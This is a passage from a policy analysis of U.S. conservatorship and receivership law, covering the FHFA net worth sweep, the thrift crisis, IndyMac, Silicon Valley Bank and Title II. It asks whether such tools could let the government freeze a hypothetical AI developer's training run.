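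She added that the sweep might have been lawful even if there were a duty to conserve, since it protected the Treasury money that the companies could still draw on. Their profits also proved insecure. A change in tax law gave Fannie Mae a loss of $6.7 billion at the end of 2017, and the company expected to draw $3.7 billion from the Treasury to cover the gap in its net worth. Both sides could have cited this loss, because it also fits Brown's warning that companies of that size were fragile with a reserve of at most $3 billion each.

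### Why FHFA won in the Supreme Court

The housing statute bars courts from restraining FHFA while it uses its powers as conservator, so the case depended on whether the sweep was within those powers, and all nine justices agreed that it was.

Justice Samuel Alito's opinion for the Supreme Court begins close to the narrow reading. It describes a conservator's mission as rehabilitation, citing *CedarMinn*. It also treats the purposes in the conservator clause as requirements, so FHFA's actions must be necessary to make the company sound and solvent, and appropriate to carry on its business and conserve its assets. The opinion does not adopt the argument that "may means may". On this reasoning alone, the shareholders would have had a strong case.

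The justices also relied on a clause near the end of the list of powers, which lets FHFA take any authorized action that it determines is "in the best interests of the regulated entity or the Agency". They emphasized the last three words. An ordinary conservator has to do what is best for the firm, but FHFA can choose a form of rehabilitation that is not best for the company if it benefits the agency and "by extension, the public it serves". The justices called this fatal to the shareholders' claim.

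Here the public meant people who depend on a stable market in which lenders can sell their mortgages. Without the sweep, the companies might have used up the Treasury's commitment on dividends and had none left to cover a bad quarter. FHFA could reasonably have preferred to remove that risk. It did not matter whether the sweep was a good business decision, or even good for the companies.

The shareholders had proposed another way to protect the Treasury's money, in which the companies would stop paying the dividend in cash and let the liquidation preference grow at 12% a year. The justices replied that this was a penalty for missing a payment and would only have postponed the cash dividend. They answered the charge that the sweep was a step toward liquidation much as the D.C. Circuit had, saying that the companies had kept operating "at full steam".

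"Rehabilitation" has an unusual meaning in this opinion. The justices accepted that under the sweep the companies could never build capital, repay the Treasury or leave conservatorship, yet they still described it as a path of rehabilitation. They seem to have meant keeping the companies useful to the mortgage market. Krimminger and Calabria used the word to mean returning a healthy company to its owners, which the justices did not treat as essential.

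In the same decision, the justices also held that the President can remove FHFA's Director at will. So the person who decides what is in the agency's best interests answers to the President. If Congress used the same design for AI, a freeze might last only until a President who disliked it took office.

### Conservators whose statutes lack the clause

The Supreme Court presented the clause as distinguishing FHFA from a typical conservator. On that reading, the decision is of little help to a conservator whose statute lacks the clause. Such a conservator would still be charged with rehabilitating the firm, without permission to put the public ahead of it.

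FHFA is less unusual than the opinion suggests. Congress gave the FDIC almost the same permission in the bank statute, which lets it do what it determines is best for the bank, "its depositors, or the [FDIC]". Brown had quoted those words in 2017 to argue that FHFA's clause didn't let it abandon a conservator's role, because courts had never read the FDIC's clause that way. She thought both clauses only made it legal for a public conservator to do business with the firm, as it may need to, for instance by lending it money. A guardian normally can't do business with the person in his care.

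After *Collins*, it is hard to see why the FDIC's clause should mean so much less than FHFA's. The D.C. Circuit had pointed out that Congress let the FDIC consider depositors but didn't tell FHFA to consider shareholders or creditors. That difference might affect how a court weighs a particular decision, but "or the Agency" has the same effect in both clauses. The reasoning therefore probably covers the two main federal agencies that act as conservators. It would not automatically cover a conservator whose powers come from a state law or court order that has no similar clause.

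The clause covers only actions that the statute already authorizes, so it can justify using an existing power for the public's benefit but can't create a new one. It also ties the public interest to the agency's own work. FHFA's duties include looking after the national housing finance markets, and the sweep arguably protected those markets. An AI regulator with a duty to protect public safety could make a similar argument about dangerous models. The argument would be much weaker if Congress put the FDIC in charge of an AI developer without changing the FDIC's duties. Congress could avoid the problem by naming public safety in the clause instead of leaving judges to infer it from the words "the Agency".

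### The damages that shareholders won

The shareholders lost their claim under the statute but also had a claim for breach of contract. A share is partly a contract between the company and the shareholder, and state law adds an unwritten promise to it, the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. Roughly, under this covenant, someone with discretion under a contract may not use it unreasonably to take away what the other side expected to gain. The D.C. Circuit had left room for contract claims in 2017, because Congress had limited court orders against FHFA without ruling out damages.

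By 2022 the implied covenant claim was the only one left in that case, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). The first jury could not agree, according to *Litigator of the Week*, a profile of the shareholders' lawyer. On August 14, 2023, a second jury found for the shareholders and awarded them $612.4 million for the loss in their shares' value. Interest brought the judgment to $812 million, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed it on July 24, 2026.

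According to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, FHFA argued that the Supreme Court's decision barred the claim. The appeals judges disagreed because the Supreme Court had ruled only on a statutory claim for a court order, not on a contract claim for damages. They also thought FHFA could have broad discretion and still have a duty to use it fairly. But they denied some of the shareholders $48 billion in restitution because awarding it would have interfered with FHFA's authority as conservator.

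Shareholders have had less success with constitutional claims. Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025) reports that another appeals court, the Federal Circuit, upheld the dismissal of a claim that the sweep took private property in violation of the Fifth Amendment.

So a conservator can stay within its statute and still owe shareholders damages for how it treated them. In FHFA's case the damages were small, less than 1% of the extra $124 billion that the companies paid under the sweep up to 2016. Damages for an AI freeze could be far larger. The jury was valuing harm to shares in two companies that had needed a rescue four years earlier, while shares in a healthy AI developer might lose tens of billions of dollars on the day a conservator stopped its research. Congress could reduce this risk by stating in advance that a conservator may halt a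 developer's work, since shareholders could then hardly claim to have expected otherwise. It might instead decide to compensate them.

### Stopping work for the public's sake

Suppose Calder's conservator stops the half-finished training run because officials think the new model would be dangerous.

On the narrow reading, public safety isn't obviously a good enough reason, and shareholders would say that a solvent company should go back to its owners. If the conservator replied that the stop was permanent and Calder could never return to normal business, Krimminger and Calabria's argument would lead to a receiver, who would have to sell the weights.

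But they define a sound bank as one that meets all of its regulator's standards and can pay its debts. By that definition, if Congress had set safety standards for frontier developers and Calder had broken them, a conservator could stop the run as part of bringing the company into compliance. Applying a phrase from banking law to AI safety would be a stretch, though Congress could write the definition into the new statute. The halt would then last until Calder met the standards, so someone would have to write standards that a developer could meet, which may be the hardest part for the most capable models.

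On the broad reading, a conservator may act for the public as long as Congress copies the "best interests" clause and gives the job to an agency with a suitable mission. Under Wood's approach, the conservator could also stop the run, because it holds the board's powers.

The courts that upheld the sweep did so for companies that were still operating. The D.C. Circuit pointed to the millions of mortgages, and the Supreme Court to the companies' full-scale operations. FHFA had taken the companies' profits but let them keep operating. A freeze would stop operations, whatever happened to the profits, and Calder's shareholders could quote those passages against it. They could also quote Alito's statement that a conservator's actions must be appropriate to carry on the business.

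The government would answer that Calder is not in liquidation, since nobody is selling its assets or collecting creditors' claims, and the shareholders still own their shares. That is a good reply to the objection that the conservator is really a receiver, because the D.C. Circuit held that a receiver's duties to creditors arise only in an actual liquidation. But it does not show that freezing a firm's work counts as carrying on its business.

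A court would probably look at how much of the business the conservator had stopped. If Calder still sells access to its finished model, it keeps its customers, most of its income and perhaps most of its staff, and the conservator can argue that the business continues without one project. That argument seems defensible on the broad reading, and also on the narrow one if dropping the project could help the company. If the conservator switches off the finished model too, Calder has no business left to carry on. The best precedent would then be the closed Washington bank of 1933, but Congress has since rewritten the law that applied to it.

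## What happened to firms placed in conservatorship?

Between 1989 and 1995, the United States government acted as conservator of 706 failed savings and loan associations, often for a year or more, largely because it couldn't yet afford to close them. This is the closest example of freezing businesses since the bank closures of 1933. None of the 706 went back to its old owners. A few firms in later conservatorships did, but the largest conservatorships, those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, have not ended.

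### The savings and loan associations

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, take deposits and lend mostly to home buyers. By early 1989 hundreds of them were insolvent, and so was the federal fund that insured their deposits. The government lacked the money to close them, which would have meant paying their depositors or paying other institutions to take them on. From February 1989, the FDIC took control of insolvent thrifts and kept them open while Congress worked on a rescue law. In August, Congress created a temporary agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC), which inherited 262 thrifts with $115 billion in assets. The number in conservatorship peaked at 353 in 1990. The fullest account of what followed is *Managing the Crisis* (1998), a history by FDIC staff. It partly judges the FDIC's own work, because the FDIC managed the RTC for its first two years.

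In each takeover, the regulator closed the old thrift and appointed the RTC as its receiver. The deposits and nearly all the assets passed immediately to a newly chartered thrift, with the RTC as its conservator. The RTC sent in a managing agent and one or more specialists in selling assets. Most employees kept their jobs and duties, but the managing agent had the final say.

The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) wanted its conservators to limit growth, end speculative activities, cut new lending and sell assets. The conservators also stopped paying the very high interest rates that many thrifts had used to attract deposits. According to the RTC's *Statistical Abstract*, thrifts that entered conservatorship with $381 billion in assets had $223 billion by the time the RTC sold or closed them, a fall of 41%. Sales brought in about $114 billion, and borrowers' repayments another $98 billion.

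Yet the thrifts kept adding assets. They made $77 billion in new loans and purchases, about a fifth of what they had held at takeover. In 1993 alone they added $17 billion, having started the year with $40 billion. Some of this was presumably spare cash put into securities, since the FDIC writes that few new loans were being made. The agency was trying to shrink these businesses, but it never stopped their new activity completely.

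The average conservatorship lasted 412 days, and the length depended heavily on funding from Congress. The RTC could not close a thrift until it had public money to cover the thrift's losses, and Congress provided that money in installments. The RTC had no money for this purpose from the end of March 1992 until mid-December 1993. Thrifts it took over in 1992 spent an average of 596 days in conservatorship, compared with 323 days for those taken over in 1990.

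Thrifts lost money, deposits and staff while they waited in conservatorship. Their operating losses fell from $5.4 billion in 1989 to $669 million in 1992, then rose to $1.3 billion in 1993 as the gap in funding kept thrifts open. Depositors withdrew $95 billion during the conservatorships, 30% of the total. Some left because the RTC had cut their interest rates, others because of the publicity. The RTC gave priority to selling or closing the thrifts that were deteriorating fastest, and it treated the loss of key employees as one sign of deterioration.

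By July 1990, the RTC and the thrifts' regulator had come to think that conservatorship itself could destroy value. They began selling some troubled thrifts before taking them over, quietly and with the managers' cooperation. They sold 39 this way, at a cost to the government of about 13% of the thrifts' assets, compared with about 20% for thrifts sold after a conservatorship. But the difference nearly disappears without the thrifts that failed in 1989, which were in the worst condition. The thrifts sold early were also ones that buyers already wanted. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that conservatorship raised the cost.

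The RTC struggled to find people to run so many firms. An early review, *Failed Thrifts*, found high turnover among managing agents and too little guidance on how to manage or shrink a thrift. Many agents came from private companies and didn't know the FDIC's procedures. A custodian of an AI developer would probably find it harder to recruit qualified people, because most of those who understand the work are employed by that company or its competitors.

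At first, lawmakers worried that the RTC would flood weak property markets with cheap buildings, but by the spring of 1990, critics wanted it to move faster. The RTC promised to sell or close 141 thrifts by the end of June, and it sold or closed 155. The rush left it holding more than half of those thrifts' assets, including many of the bad loans, and contributed to accounting problems that lasted for years.

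All 706 conservatorships ended in a second receivership. In about two-thirds of them, the RTC sold the deposits and some of the assets to a healthy institution. In the rest, it paid off the insured depositors, directly or through another bank.

### How a freeze would differ

The thrifts are the closest precedent for freezing a business. The government took control of them, kept most of the staff, restricted the activity that had caused the trouble, and stayed in control for months or years until it could decide what to do. A custodian freezing Calder, the invented AI developer, would do much the same.

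But the RTC was preparing thrifts for sale, so it counted a shrinking business as progress. Calder's custodian would have failed if the engineers and computers were gone when the freeze ended. The RTC also had income from existing mortgages after a thrift stopped making new loans, whereas a half-trained model produces no revenue.

Nobody needed to restart the thrifts, either. Buyers mainly wanted their deposits and branches, and a healthy bank could make loans from those branches with its own staff. A buyer or a returning board would find it harder to restart Calder's training run without the people who designed it.

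The biggest difference between the thrifts and Calder might be their customers. Federal insurance protected most of the thrifts' depositors from loss, but depositors still withdrew nearly a third of the money. Calder's customers would have no such protection and could switch to a competitor's model in an afternoon. Unlike the thrifts' deposits, though, Calder's model weights would remain if customers left.

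### CrossLand and IndyMac

By 1998, the FDIC had used its own conservatorship power only once, for CrossLand, a savings bank in Brooklyn. It took over CrossLand in January 1992 because it expected running the bank for a while to cost less than selling it immediately. In August 1993, it sold the bank to 42 institutional investors for $332 million, according to Bloomberg News' *FDIC Approves Sale of CrossLand Federal Savings for $332 Mln* (1993).

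The GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Failed Bank* (1994) that the sale met the legal requirement to choose the cheapest option, but that the FDIC had not achieved the $517 million in savings it had projected from waiting. The failure was estimated at the time to cost the insurance fund nearly $890 million. The GAO noted that CrossLand had shrunk from about $7.3 billion in assets to $5.2 billion by the time of the sale. Still, it left conservatorship as a working bank with new owners, which none of the RTC's thrifts did in quite the same way.

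The FDIC used the power again for IndyMac, a California mortgage lender with about $32 billion in assets. In July 2008, depositors withdrew $1.3 billion in 11 days, and regulators closed the bank on July 11. The FDIC became receiver of the old bank and conservator of a new one, IndyMac Federal, as the RTC had done with the thrifts. The Congressional Research Service notes that a conservatorship may mean only that the FDIC had to act without its usual time to prepare. That seems to fit IndyMac, which had just suffered a run.

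A few days before its takeover, IndyMac halted most new mortgage lending, its main business, and announced 3,800 job cuts. The conservator kept the branches open, collected payments on existing mortgages, and began offering struggling borrowers easier terms so that fewer would lose their homes. It did not try to rebuild the lending business. In March 2009, after eight months, the FDIC sold most of what remained to a group of private investors, who renamed it OneWest Bank.

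The FDIC first estimated the cost to its fund at $4 billion to $8 billion, but the estimate had risen to $10.7 billion by the time of the sale. House prices were falling throughout those months, so the conservatorship alone doesn't explain the increase. But the FDIC had chosen to hold the assets while they lost value, and a custodian freezing an AI developer would take a similar risk with the developer's chips.

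### Credit unions that went back to their members

Credit unions are nonprofit banks owned by the people who use them. Their federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), can make itself conservator when it finds this necessary to conserve a credit union's assets or to protect its members or the insurance fund. It can keep control until it lets the credit union continue in business or liquidates it.

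The largest of these conservatorships ended in liquidation. In March 2009, the NCUA took over U.S. Central and Western Corporate, which provided banking services to other credit unions. Together they had about $57 billion in assets, much of it in mortgage securities that had collapsed in value. The NCUA ran them for 18 months and began liquidating them in October 2010, moving their services to temporary successors so that the credit unions relying on them could keep working.

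Municipal Credit Union in New York, which served city workers and had about $3 billion in assets, recovered. Its chief executive admitted to embezzling millions of dollars, and in May 2019 the state regulator took possession of the credit union and appointed the NCUA as conservator. The members got it back about two years later. Texans Credit Union, which had lost heavily on commercial property, entered conservatorship in April 2011 and also returned to its members after several years.

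Municipal is probably the most useful comparison for an AI developer, because its trouble began with its management. The conservator could replace the leadership, repair the controls and leave. But members could use their accounts and borrow money throughout. The NCUA had no reason to stop the credit union's main work, and it had a clear idea of what a repaired credit union would look like.

### Why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac got a conservator

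When FHFA took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, its Director, James Lockhart, described conservatorship as a way to stabilize a troubled company and return it to normal business. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson said he would commit taxpayers' money to the two companies only under conservatorship. FHFA said the conservatorships had no exact end date and would last until it had restored the companies to a safe and solvent condition.

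Receivership was an unattractive alternative because a receiver would have had to liquidate both companies and put their creditors through a claims process during a financial crisis. Investors around the world held the companies' debt, and many had assumed that the government backed it. The Congressional Research Service reports that before the takeover, Treasury spokespersons had said there were no plans to use the new power to support the companies. By the end of 2008, the Treasury had bought $14 billion of their preferred shares and $71 billion of mortgage-backed securities.

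Paulson called the next period a "time out", during which the country would decide what the two companies should become. Lockhart's purpose, by contrast, was to restore them to health, and a conservator can tell when that is done. Paulson's pause had no natural end because it depended on a decision that Congress has still not made. A freeze on AI work would also lack a natural end if officials imposed it to gain time to think.

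The companies kept buying and guaranteeing mortgages with little interruption, though FHFA stopped their lobbying and their dividends to ordinary shareholders. They did have to shrink their holdings of mortgages as investments, which they had borrowed heavily to fund. The agreement with the Treasury allowed each company to hold up to $850 billion at the end of 2009 and then required a reduction of 10% a year. Officials later sped this up, and by the end of 2018 each company held less than $250 billion.

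That is good evidence that a conservator can wind down one risky activity over years while the rest of a large company operates normally. But conditions were favorable, because mortgages shrink as borrowers repay them and the companies could earn fees from guarantees instead. Training may be harder to separate from the rest of an AI developer's business, since customers tend to leave a company whose models stop improving.

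### Rebuilding capital, and the stalled release

For years the net worth sweep sent nearly all the companies' profits to the Treasury, so they could not build up capital. In September 2019, FHFA and the Treasury agreed that Fannie Mae could keep up to $25 billion and Freddie Mac up to $20 billion. The two agencies suspended the payments altogether in January 2021, and the companies' combined net worth grew to about $154 billion by the end of 2024. That was still less than the $283 billion that FHFA's 2020 capital rule would have required for the business the companies had when FHFA wrote the rule.

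Under the suspension, the Treasury's liquidation preference, its claim ahead of other shareholders, rises by about a dollar for each dollar that a company keeps. By the end of 2024, this claim exceeded $300 billion. New investors would be unlikely to buy shares in companies that owed the government so much, so the Treasury would probably have to give up or convert part of its claim before a release from conservatorship. Under a January 2025 agreement, the Treasury must also consent to any release.

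During 2025, the Trump administration discussed selling shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to the public, but by autumn 2026 it had put off the decision. *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (Mueller, 2026) reported that on October 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to take up the companies' ownership in "the next year, the year after". In November, *How the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Privatization Fell Apart* (Pascus, 2026) reported that the push had already collapsed, for reasons involving President Trump and Bill Pulte, whom Trump had put in charge of FHFA.

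Shareholders have kept pressing for the conservatorships to end. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, for example, has urged the administration to end them by the end of 2027 (McAlinden, 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*). His warning that Democrats could weaponize the two companies is also relevant to a freeze, since a new President might keep control of a frozen firm and use it for something else.

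September 2028 is the one date ahead that might force a decision on releasing the companies, because the Treasury's right to buy 79.9% of each company's common shares for almost nothing expires then. This is presumably the 2028 deadline that the investor Michael Burry had in mind in July, as reported in *Influential investor updates Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac outlook* (Sinnock, 2026). But the Treasury could use or extend the right without releasing either company.

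### Do conservatorships become permanent?

| Firms | Conservatorship | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 706 thrifts | 1989–1995 | 412 days on average | Receivership, after a sale or a payout to depositors |
| CrossLand | 1992–1993 | 19 months | Sale to private investors |
| IndyMac Federal | 2008–2009 | 8 months | Sale of most of the bank to private investors |
| U.S. Central and Western Corporate | 2009–2010 | 18 months | Liquidation |
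| Municipal Credit Union | 2019–2021 | About 2 years | Return to its members |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 2008 to the present | Over 18 years | Still in conservatorship |

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the exception in this table, partly because they have been profitable in most years since 2012. The thrifts lost money every day, so each month of delay added to a bill that Congress would eventually have to pay. With Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in conservatorship, home buyers can get mortgages, and a badly handled release could make those mortgages more expensive, so a politician takes very little risk by leaving the conservatorships alone.

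A deadline may also help. Congress set a closing date for the RTC and later moved it up a year, to the end of 1995, and the agency finished on time. Congress gave FHFA no deadline for ending a conservatorship.

How long an AI developer stayed frozen would depend partly on its funding. If nobody paid its bills, the freeze would soon have to end. If Congress paid them, or the developer could cover them with fees from its finished model, officials could prolong the freeze for as long as they found the decision awkward. An expiry date in the law would force them to decide, but the developer's staff and investors would then know how long they had to wait, and an unsafe model might be no safer when the date arrived.

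### Are they only a waiting room for liquidation?

The RTC never meant to restore the thrifts, and their old owners had lost control before the conservatorships began. U.S. Central and Western Corporate ended in liquidation, while CrossLand and much of IndyMac survived as businesses under new owners. Of the cases here, only the two ordinary credit unions returned to their previous owners.

Almost all these firms were failing when the government took them over, so their outcomes are a poor guide to an AI developer's odds. At the end of September 1989, the thrifts in conservatorship owed about $124 billion and had $112 billion in assets, many of which were worth less than the books showed. Even a conservator who did the job well would have lost most firms in that condition. The thrifts that failed in 1989 cost the government far more, relative to their size, than those it took over later, which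 suggests that a firm's condition mattered more than what the conservator did with it.

Calder can pay its debts, so it might be much more likely to survive. But no conservator in the table had to stop a healthy firm's main work, keep its people together and later start the work again. Municipal Credit Union was probably the healthiest of these firms, and its conservator kept it open every day.

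## Does receivership end the business or only the company?

A receiver ends the company, but the business often carries on under another owner. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 3,520 American banks have failed since Congress created the FDIC in 1933. In about 71% of those failures, another bank bought assets and took over deposits. In 27%, the FDIC paid off the depositors and sold the assets itself.

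### The receiver's three routes

An older FDIC handbook describes how the agency's staff close a bank. They take custody of the premises and records, put up notices and change the locks. They work with the bank's employees to bring every account up to date and list all assets and debts. The next step depends mainly on whether anyone wants to buy the bank.

If nobody makes an acceptable offer, the FDIC pays the insured depositors, either in cash or by moving their insured deposits to a healthy bank. It then sells the loans, buildings and other assets over time and pays the remaining creditors in order of priority. Depositors with more than the insured amount may get an early payment, usually 50 to 80 cents on the dollar, based on what the FDIC expects the assets to sell for. Of the three routes, this is the closest to what people usually mean by liquidation, because the branches close and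 the bank stops lending. But borrowers still owe the money on their existing loans to whoever buys those loans.

Before 1933, depositors generally had to wait for the receiver to sell the assets. This took about six years on average, and 21 years in one case. Depositors in banks that failed in the 1920s got back roughly 60% of their money. According to the handbook, there were also concerns that officials handed out receiverships as political favors and that receivers prolonged the work to earn more. A custodian of a frozen AI developer would have a similar incentive if its pay depended on how long the freeze lasted.

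The FDIC most often resolves a failed bank through a purchase and assumption, in which a healthy bank buys some or all of the failed bank's assets and takes on its deposits. The FDIC invites bids from qualified banks, and a bank that closes on a Friday can often reopen under its new owner on Monday.

Suppose a failed bank owes its depositors $100 million, all of it insured, and has assets worth $90 million to another bank. That bank might take on both the deposits and the assets if the FDIC adds $8 million in cash, because it thinks the customers are worth the remaining $2 million. If the FDIC instead paid the depositors itself and sold the assets piece by piece for $80 million, it would lose $20 million, so under its least-cost rule it would choose the sale to the other bank.

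The buyer doesn't take on the old bank's shareholders or most of its general creditors. Depositors are repaid before general creditors and hold most of a bank's debt, so general creditors usually get nothing.

A large or complicated bank may take longer to sell. The FDIC can then set up a bridge bank with a temporary national bank charter. The receiver moves deposits and assets into the bridge bank, which serves customers and keeps performing the failed bank's contracts until the FDIC finds a buyer.

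A bridge bank resembles a conservatorship in that a public agency temporarily runs the business. But the old shareholders can't get the business back from a bridge bank, because their only claim is on the old company, which no longer owns the business.

### Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and had about $200 billion in assets. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured, and rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, it announced that it needed to raise money to cover losses, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. California's bank regulator closed it that Friday and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

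At first, the FDIC planned something close to a payoff. Insured depositors would get their money by Monday, and uninsured depositors would get an advance, then more as the FDIC sold assets. Over the weekend, as customers started to run on other banks, officials decided to protect every depositor in full. They used an exception to the least-cost rule for failures that threaten the whole financial system. The Treasury Secretary must approve the exception after consulting the President, and two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must support it. The FDIC then moved all the deposits to a bridge bank.

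Two weeks later First-Citizens, a North Carolina bank, took over the bridge bank's deposits and loans, and the FDIC agreed to share some of the losses. Zhang puts the cost to the insurance fund at around $20 billion.

The old owners, who held shares in the parent company, SVB Financial Group, had lost control of the bank on the Friday. The parent filed for bankruptcy a week later. The FDIC also removed the senior managers. But customers could still use their accounts, and the 17 branches reopened as part of First-Citizens, which kept the Silicon Valley Bank name for the division it had bought. To keep the staff at work, the FDIC had offered them 45 days' employment at one and a half times their normal pay.

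Regulators closed First Republic, a San Francisco bank with about $230 billion in assets, early on May 1, 2023. The FDIC immediately sold all its deposits and most of its assets to JPMorgan Chase, so no bridge bank was needed. Here too, shareholders lost control of the bank, but its 84 branches opened that day as JPMorgan branches, and JPMorgan later offered jobs, some of them temporary, to most of the staff.

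The extra pay at Silicon Valley Bank may be the most useful detail for planning a freeze. The FDIC presumably expected staff to leave and paid them to stay. But it needed them for only a few weeks, and they had customers to serve. A custodian freezing an AI developer might have to keep researchers for years with much less for them to do.

### A new Fannie Mae with the old charter

FHFA has never acted as receiver of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. If it did, it would have to set up a bridge entity, which the 2008 housing statute calls a limited-life regulated entity. For a Federal Home Loan Bank, FHFA could choose whether to create one.

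Under section 4617 of the U.S. Code, as soon as FHFA organizes the new company, it receives the old company's charter. FHFA appoints five to ten directors and decides which assets and debts to transfer. The transferred debts can't exceed the transferred assets, and the new company owes nothing to the old shareholders. It can start without capital and pays no tax. If nobody will lend to it on ordinary terms, FHFA can let it promise to repay new lenders before its other creditors.

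FHFA must wind up the new company within two years, but the Director can grant up to three one-year extensions. The company can continue past that limit if FHFA sells at least 80% of its stock to private investors. It then stops being a limited-life entity, and FHFA has a year to sell any remaining stock, or up to three years with an extension.

So FHFA could liquidate Fannie Mae, and a few years later private investors could own a company that had the same charter and bought the same kinds of mortgages. The liquidation would mainly replace the owners and leave some of the debts with the old company.

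A bridge entity might also hold a frozen AI developer's assets. The housing statute lets FHFA give a bridge entity "any other temporary function" consistent with the section, and a similar AI law might let one guard model weights. If that law set the same time limits, the agency would have to sell the entity or wind it up within five years.

### Title II: a receiver and no conservator

Congress used the same device in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets the FDIC take over large financial companies whose failure would endanger the financial system. It mainly covers companies that are not insured banks, such as the parent companies of banks. Such a takeover typically requires the same approvals as the exception used for Silicon Valley Bank.

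Title II provides for a receiver but not a conservator, a choice Congress made in response to the 2008 financial crisis. The government had lent to or invested in firms such as Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG because officials feared the effects of their collapse. Most of the firms repaid the money with interest, but voters resented covering the losses of companies that had kept their profits in good years. Senator Chris Dodd, who led the Senate Banking Committee, said the bill would guarantee that "when large firms fail, they fail". Managers would lose their jobs, shareholders and creditors would take losses, and taxpayers would not pay.

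Section 5384 of the U.S. Code puts most of this into law. Its stated purposes also include reducing moral hazard, the tendency of firms to take bigger risks when they expect a rescue. Congress probably left out conservatorship because a conservator might have kept a failed company alive for its old shareholders.

Section 5394 of the U.S. Code requires the FDIC to liquidate every company it takes over under Title II, and bars it from using taxpayers' money to prevent a liquidation. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to pay for the liquidation, but must repay the loan from the company's assets or by charging the financial industry.

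Title II also omits the power, found in the bank and housing statutes, to "preserve and conserve" assets. Section 5390 of the U.S. Code instead lets the receiver "manage" assets in a way that maximizes their value in the liquidation. This wording would make it harder for a receiver to justify leaving valuable assets idle.

Yet the same section lists moving assets to a bridge company as one way to liquidate. The bridge can last two years, with up to three one-year extensions, as under the housing statute. If the FDIC sells a majority of the bridge's stock, it can turn the bridge into an ordinary state corporation that is no longer temporary.

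The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) explains how this would work for a giant banking group:

1. The FDIC becomes receiver of the parent company only. The banks and other subsidiaries below it stay open.
2. It moves the parent's ownership of those subsidiaries to a bridge company, and leaves the shareholders and most unsecured creditors behind.
3. It replaces the most senior leaders, tries to keep other key staff, and uses the group's own resources to rebuild the subsidiaries' capital.
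4. It sells or closes some of the businesses.
5. It gives creditors securities in the new company in exchange for their claims, and the bridge ends.

The FDIC expects this to take nine months or longer and to produce one or more smaller companies under private control. Most of the business would continue throughout. If Calder, the invented AI developer, kept its laboratory in a subsidiary, a receiver following this plan would take over the parent while the laboratory went on training models.

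### Would regulators use it?

Regulators have never used Title II. In a 2024 speech, Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, acknowledged that until they carry out such a resolution successfully, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Wilmarth argues in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* that the losses imposed on the parent's shareholders and bondholders would not cover the cost, so another bailout would remain possible.

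Zhang also argues more broadly that Title II can't calm a panic that has already spread across the system, because it deals with one firm at a time. Zhang adds that regulators are unlikely to try an untested method during a panic, when a mistake could put millions of people out of work and powerful investors are demanding a rescue.

Zhang's main evidence is from 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had filed a plan in 2022 for its own failure, which included selling the whole bank. Regulators instead guaranteed its uninsured deposits and offered emergency loans to the entire banking sector. The Swiss regulator had called Credit Suisse's emergency plans "effective and ready to implement" a year before the bank collapsed, but the government still arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with public money at risk.

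The Swiss case is stronger, because American regulators did put Silicon Valley Bank into receivership, set up a bridge bank and sell it, much as its plan had suggested. They departed from the usual approach by protecting uninsured depositors from all losses. Title II doesn't cover insured banks, so it could have applied only to the bank's parent.

Zhang wants Congress to widen the regime so that regulators can practice on firms whose failure would do real but limited damage. This would lower the threshold from $250 billion in assets to perhaps $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 bank holding companies. Zhang compares this with emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, which took nine months to set up six programs in the 2008 crisis but, with that experience, launched 13 in two months during the pandemic. Zhang concedes that Congress is unlikely to agree.

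Changing the threshold also might not be enough, because the $250 billion figure determines which banking groups must file plans for their own failure. Title II has no fixed list of companies, and the FDIC says officials would decide case by case whether a failure called for it. They must consider whether an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, and such harm would be hard to show for a $25 billion company. Congress would probably have to relax that test too.

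Zhang's point about practice probably applies to AI too. An agency that had never taken over a developer might hesitate to start with one of the largest in an emergency. It would also have few chances to learn on smaller cases, because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. By comparison, at least one bank has failed in all but five years since 1933.

### Closing, stopping and destroying

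Closing a company, stopping its work and destroying its assets are separate acts. When the government closed Silicon Valley Bank, its banking business continued and its loans survived. IndyMac had stopped most of its new lending before regulators closed it. An AI developer could delete an old model's weights and stay in business.

The table applies this to Calder, assuming that its receiver has powers like the FDIC's and no special instructions about AI.

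| Receiver's route | The company | The training run | The model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the assets separately | Ends | Stops, unless a buyer resumes it | Go to the highest bidder |
| Sell the business whole | Ends | Continues if the buyer wants it to | Go to the buyer |
| Move the business to a bridge entity | Ends | Continues if the agency in charge wants it to | Stay with the bridge entity until a sale or wind-up |

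None of these routes destroys the weights, because a receiver has to get a good price for valuable assets and would have no reason to delete them. If a receiver sold copies to several buyers, more copies would be in circulation than before.

Anyone proposing a receiver for an AI company would therefore have to specify which of the three acts they want. Stopping training would require a separate legal order that binds whoever owns the weights after the company is gone.

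## Does any existing or proposed law allow a custodian over an AI developer?

None of the federal takeover statutes covers an ordinary AI developer. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would let the government order a developer to stop work, but the company's own managers would stay in charge of the stopped work. The only proposal covered here that names a conservator comes from a think tank and would apply only to companies that are failing or about to fail.

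### Whom the government can take over now

The takeover statutes cover only financial firms: banks, credit unions, the housing finance companies that FHFA oversees, and the other large financial companies under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act. Calder, the invented AI developer, is none of these, so officials could not use the statutes to appoint a conservator over it even if they had good evidence that its half-trained model was dangerous.

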